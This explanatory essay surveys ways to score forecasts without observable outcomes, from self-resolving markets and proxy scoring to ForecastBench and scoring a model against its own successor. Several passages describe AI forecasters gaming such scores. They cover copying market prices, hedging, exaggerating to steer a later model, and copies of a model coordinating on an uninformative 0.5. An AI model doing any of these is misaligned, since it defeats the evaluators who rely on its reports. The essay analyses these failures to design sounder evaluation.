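Machine learning researchers have trained predictions on later predictions for decades. In 1988, Richard Sutton described a family of such methods, called temporal-difference learning, with the example of someone who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If Monday's forecast is 50 percent and Tuesday's is 75 percent, the method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. In its simplest form, it changes a prediction v by

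a × (next prediction − v),

where a is a small step size. The last prediction of the week has no successor, so it moves towards 1 if it rains on Saturday and towards 0 if it doesn't.

One of Sutton's test problems shows the role of this last step. A token starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The task is to predict, from each square, the probability that the token will leave on the right. Each prediction should equal the average of the predictions for the two neighboring squares. If leaving on the left counts as 0 and leaving on the right as 1, only one set of predictions fits: 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

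Without those two outcomes, any five evenly spaced numbers fit, including 0.5 in every square. If training starts with 0.5 everywhere, no prediction changes, because each already matches its neighbors. Temporal-difference learning can therefore carry information from an outcome back to much earlier predictions, but it can't produce that information without an outcome.

### Markets that settle themselves

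Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market for questions without observable outcomes. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and give a single probability. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α. The final report r then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the market from a probability of a to one of q receives

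r ln(q/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)).

This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged over the two outcomes as if r were the true probability. Suppose the market stands at 0.6 and will end at r = 0.9. A participant who moves it to 0.8 earns 0.19, and one who moves it to 0.5 loses 0.14.

The last k participants get a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrives after them. The market ends at random, so participants can't tell whether they are among the last k. If k is 20 and the market lasts for 70 reports on average, each participant has about a 25 percent chance of getting the flat fee.

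The measure of distance between a participant's forecast and the final report has to remove two temptations. One is to influence the reference forecaster. In an example from the paper, the first participant believes 0.49 but could plausibly have had evidence for 0.99. The second has almost no evidence and trusts the first. If the first honestly reports 0.49, the second reports nearly the same, and the first has a log loss of about 0.69. If the first claims 0.99, the second again reports nearly the same, and the loss is only about 0.06. The forecasts agree in both cases, but the logarithmic score rewards agreement more when the forecasts are confident. Squared distance would remove this bonus for confidence, but it wouldn't deter the lie, because both losses would be below 0.00001.

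The organizer could prevent steering by hiding the report from the reference forecaster, but the model making the report would then be tempted to hedge towards the common prior instead. In the earlier example of two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, a model that believes 0.8 does best by reporting 0.608. The best report rises to 0.743 if the reference forecaster has seen five independent pieces of evidence of the same quality, and to 0.785 if it has seen ten.

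More independent evidence weakens steering in the same way, because it reduces the influence of any one report. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence is enough. If each participant's evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time, 21 further participants keep the expected final report within 0.01 of a participant's true belief, whatever that participant reports. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, the formula gives 149. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives an upper limit on the distortion.

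The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that participants are rational, risk-neutral and share a common prior. It also assumes that their evidence is independent given the true answer, so that any agreement beyond chance comes from the truth. Ordinary prediction markets need the same assumptions to guarantee honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues also assume that nobody's evidence is arbitrarily weak or strong.

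An uninformative equilibrium still exists. If the market opens at 0.5 and everyone expects everyone else to repeat that number, nobody improves on the previous report, so all payments are zero. Anyone who honestly moves the market to 0.9 loses 0.51 if it ends at 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that participants have little reason to settle on an equilibrium that pays nothing. Paying nothing for uninformative reports is better than paying for agreement, which can reward them more than honest ones. But when research takes a lot of effort, participants may prefer to skip it and earn nothing rather than do it for a small payment.

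If the organizer scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later, participants can alternate between 0 and 1 and earn unlimited amounts. Scoring every report against the single final one prevents this. An organizer with k trusted forecasters can also place them at the end. This gives the people just before them a reason to be honest, their honesty does the same for the people before them, and so on back to the start.

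### How well do reference forecasts work with people?

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments with their market to future work, but researchers have tested simpler methods that also score people against better forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial described earlier, in which one group tried to predict superforecasters' answers. The questions concerned quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases nearly four weeks ahead, and participants gave a median and four other percentiles for each. In the two groups with accuracy incentives, the five best forecasters won $100 each, and in the control group the researchers drew the winners at random. The table shows standardized errors, so lower numbers are better.

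| Group | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the middle estimate, the two incentives worked equally well. On all five percentiles, people scored against outcomes did slightly but significantly better (p = 0.03). That measure is hard to interpret, though, because it uses the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster would score best by giving the mean of their distribution for all five.

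The trial tested reference forecasts under good conditions because the superforecasters were competing for a prize for accuracy against real outcomes, so their answers linked the other group's scores to those outcomes.

For questions without outcomes, Karger and colleagues recommend having two teams of skilled forecasters each try to predict the other team's median. An organizer can then ask directly about a policy's effect, which scoring by outcomes doesn't allow. In 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with no new policy and with each of several policies imposed immediately. According to Lehmann, the teams' medians were fairly similar. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since each team was trying to match the other.

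The paper acknowledges this difficulty and describes three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and careful work leads everyone to the same answer, only the last equilibrium remains, but the scoring then in effect relies on that forecaster's honesty instead of the outcome.

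Forecasters may also ignore evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5 percent. Sharing is essential because one person's discovery wouldn't otherwise change the team's median.

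Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range forecasts of catastrophes, where feedback from outcomes is slow. But the trial's questions resolved within a month, so its results can't show how well either team would judge events a century away.

### Can a crowd's average identify good forecasters?

An evaluator can also build a reference from the forecasts themselves. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) score each forecast by its squared distance from this reference, which they call a proxy. They prove that this score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true probability. The proxy can be noisy, but its average can't be closer to 0.5, or further from it, than the true probability is.

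A plain average of forecasts often leans towards 0.5, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push it outwards. If the average is m, their proxy is

m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 0.7 into about 0.84. The right amount of adjustment depends on how much evidence people share. If everyone has seen exactly the same evidence, the average needs no adjustment, and the formula makes it overconfident.

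They tested how often the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters, using 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, the proxy picked the better forecaster an estimated 73 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, probably because its scores were less noisy. With more questions, its small bias mattered more, and its accuracy seemed to level off below that of real outcomes.

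These forecasters weren't trying to score well against the proxy, so the study measures how well the method evaluates people but doesn't test how they would respond to it. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues that did test incentives, for low-probability events. Forecasts were more accurate with proxy-score incentives than with no incentives, and about as accurate as with Brier-score incentives.

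### How ForecastBench scored open questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark has used this idea with language models. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes sets of 1,000 questions released every two weeks. Four of the nine question sources are prediction markets or forecasting sites. Until a question from one of these four resolved, the benchmark scored a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. After the question resolved, the benchmark used the ordinary Brier score instead.

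Karger and colleagues justify the interim score by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as a question nears its end. The crowd also has a reason to be accurate, since real outcomes eventually settle most of these markets. But the score can penalize a model for having better evidence than the crowd. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.4, and a model with better evidence correctly forecasts 0.7. The model's interim loss is 0.09, while a model that copies the crowd has a loss of zero. The better forecast gets credit only when the crowd moves toward it or the question resolves.

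Copying is possible in practice. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that models in the benchmark's tournament category see the current market forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, Dominus (2026) examined how this affects scores on resolved questions. On an index where always answering 0.5 scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

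Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, which saw a price ten days older. Real outcomes could at least show which models made the market's forecast worse. An interim score based on the crowd's forecast can't show when a model improves on that forecast.

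### Letting a later AI model settle the question

An organizer could also announce today that a future AI model will read the evidence available in 2030 and settle a question that no human can settle now. AI agents already do part of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), agents that search the web wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. Those questions were about events the agents could look up. On a contested question, today's forecasters would score best by predicting the later model's judgment, as they would with a human panel.

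If the later model might hedge, scoring against it would reward hedging now. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.9, but there is a 30 percent chance that the later model will fail to resolve the question and answer 0.5. Otherwise, its answers will average 0.9. The forecaster's best report today is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The organizer can restore the best report to 0.9 by canceling the question when the later model fails to resolve it, provided the chance of canceling doesn't depend on the true answer.

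A later model also needs information that the earlier one lacked. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* screens for questions on which forecasters should "expect to learn something between now and when the question resolves". Without new information, the later model's answer at best repeats the earlier one, and comparing the two tests only consistency.

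Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, scores predictions against a person's later judgment. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after reading a series of arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes the arguments and gets more reward the further it shifts the first model's prediction. If the first model predicts 0.5 and the adversary has an argument that will persuade the person to answer 0.8, the adversary is rewarded for showing it. The first model then learns to predict 0.8 from the start. Ideally, training ends when no argument can move the prediction further.

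This removes one kind of hedging. The adversary can easily profit when a model answers 0.5 but good arguments would move the person away from 0.5. But the final judgment is still a person's belief. If the person can't follow any of the arguments and stays at 0.5, the model should predict 0.5, even if it could give a more accurate answer. If a false argument persuades the person and no available counterargument corrects the mistake, the model should predict the mistaken belief.

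### Testing whether a model's beliefs move predictably

If a forecaster uses evidence well, its current forecast should not predict the direction of its next revision. An evaluator can test this without outcomes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line fitted to predict each change in belief from the belief before it, and it should be zero.

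When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. Beliefs that started high tended to rise further relative to those that started low, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on contested opinions. With a slope of 0.037, a gap of 0.10 between two beliefs grows to about 0.104 in one step, and would reach 0.144 after ten steps if the slope stayed the same.

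On forecasting questions, setups with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. But the setups with slopes near zero scored only slightly better than a constant forecast of 0.5. A model that never changes its opinion gets a perfect Martingale Score of zero, however wrong the opinion is. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective in future work, but this could reward a model simply for ignoring new evidence.

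*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents and corrects for errors in measuring their beliefs. Random errors make the slope look more negative than it is, because an estimate that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. They are therefore unlikely to explain the positive slopes in He and colleagues' study.

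The biochemistry study also uses a second test, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. For a well-behaved forecaster, the average squared change in belief equals the average fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). In the example with later forecasts of 0.98 and 0.66, the average squared change is 0.0192, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.0708. A forecaster whose average squared change is larger than the fall in uncertainty is overreacting to noise. One who always says 0.5 passes the test because both quantities are zero.

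### When the later forecaster is a descendant of the same model

Developers could score a model's forecasts against those of its successor, perhaps the same model after another year of training. A successor is a good reference forecaster in one respect, because it has probably learned most of what its predecessor knew, and the favorable case depends on that. Developers can make this more likely by storing the predecessor's evidence and reasoning and showing them to the successor.

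A later model can inherit an earlier model's mistakes. Suppose both have learned from the same misleading sources and assign 0.9 to a claim that warrants 0.3. The earlier model's forecast would match the later one almost perfectly, while a model that had overcome the error and honestly reported 0.3 would get a worse score. Adding more generations doesn't help unless one of them learns from evidence that contradicts the error.

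*From Drift to Coherence (2026)* studies an extreme case, in which a model answers a question repeatedly while seeing its own previous answers. The paper defines a martingale test, which the model passes if its probabilities don't drift systematically. The model receives no new facts about the world between answers, so passing the test shows that its belief is stable, but the belief may still be wrong.

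A predecessor may also influence its successor directly if the developer trains the new model on the old one's answers. Suppose the successor's report is an even mixture of the predecessor's report and a fresh, unbiased judgment. Under squared distance, the predecessor still scores best by reporting honestly, but the penalty for reporting 0.5 when it believes 0.9 falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If nine tenths of the successor's report comes from the predecessor, the penalty falls to 0.0016.

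Under the logarithmic score, such influence rewards exaggeration. With an even mixture, a predecessor that believes 0.6 does best by reporting about 0.82, because its report makes the successor more confident. This is the steering problem from the self-resolving market. Adding participants solves it there only because they bring independent evidence, and a hundred copies of one model that have read the same documents bring no more evidence than one copy.

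Copies of a model may also coordinate without communicating. Human forecasters who want to agree on an uninformative answer have to guess what the others will do, but a model can often predict its successor's habits from its own, including a habit of forecasting 0.5 on questions that nobody will check. The successor is a better reference if it has access to later news, experimental results or other evidence that its predecessor couldn't have influenced, because its forecasts then depend partly on what happened.
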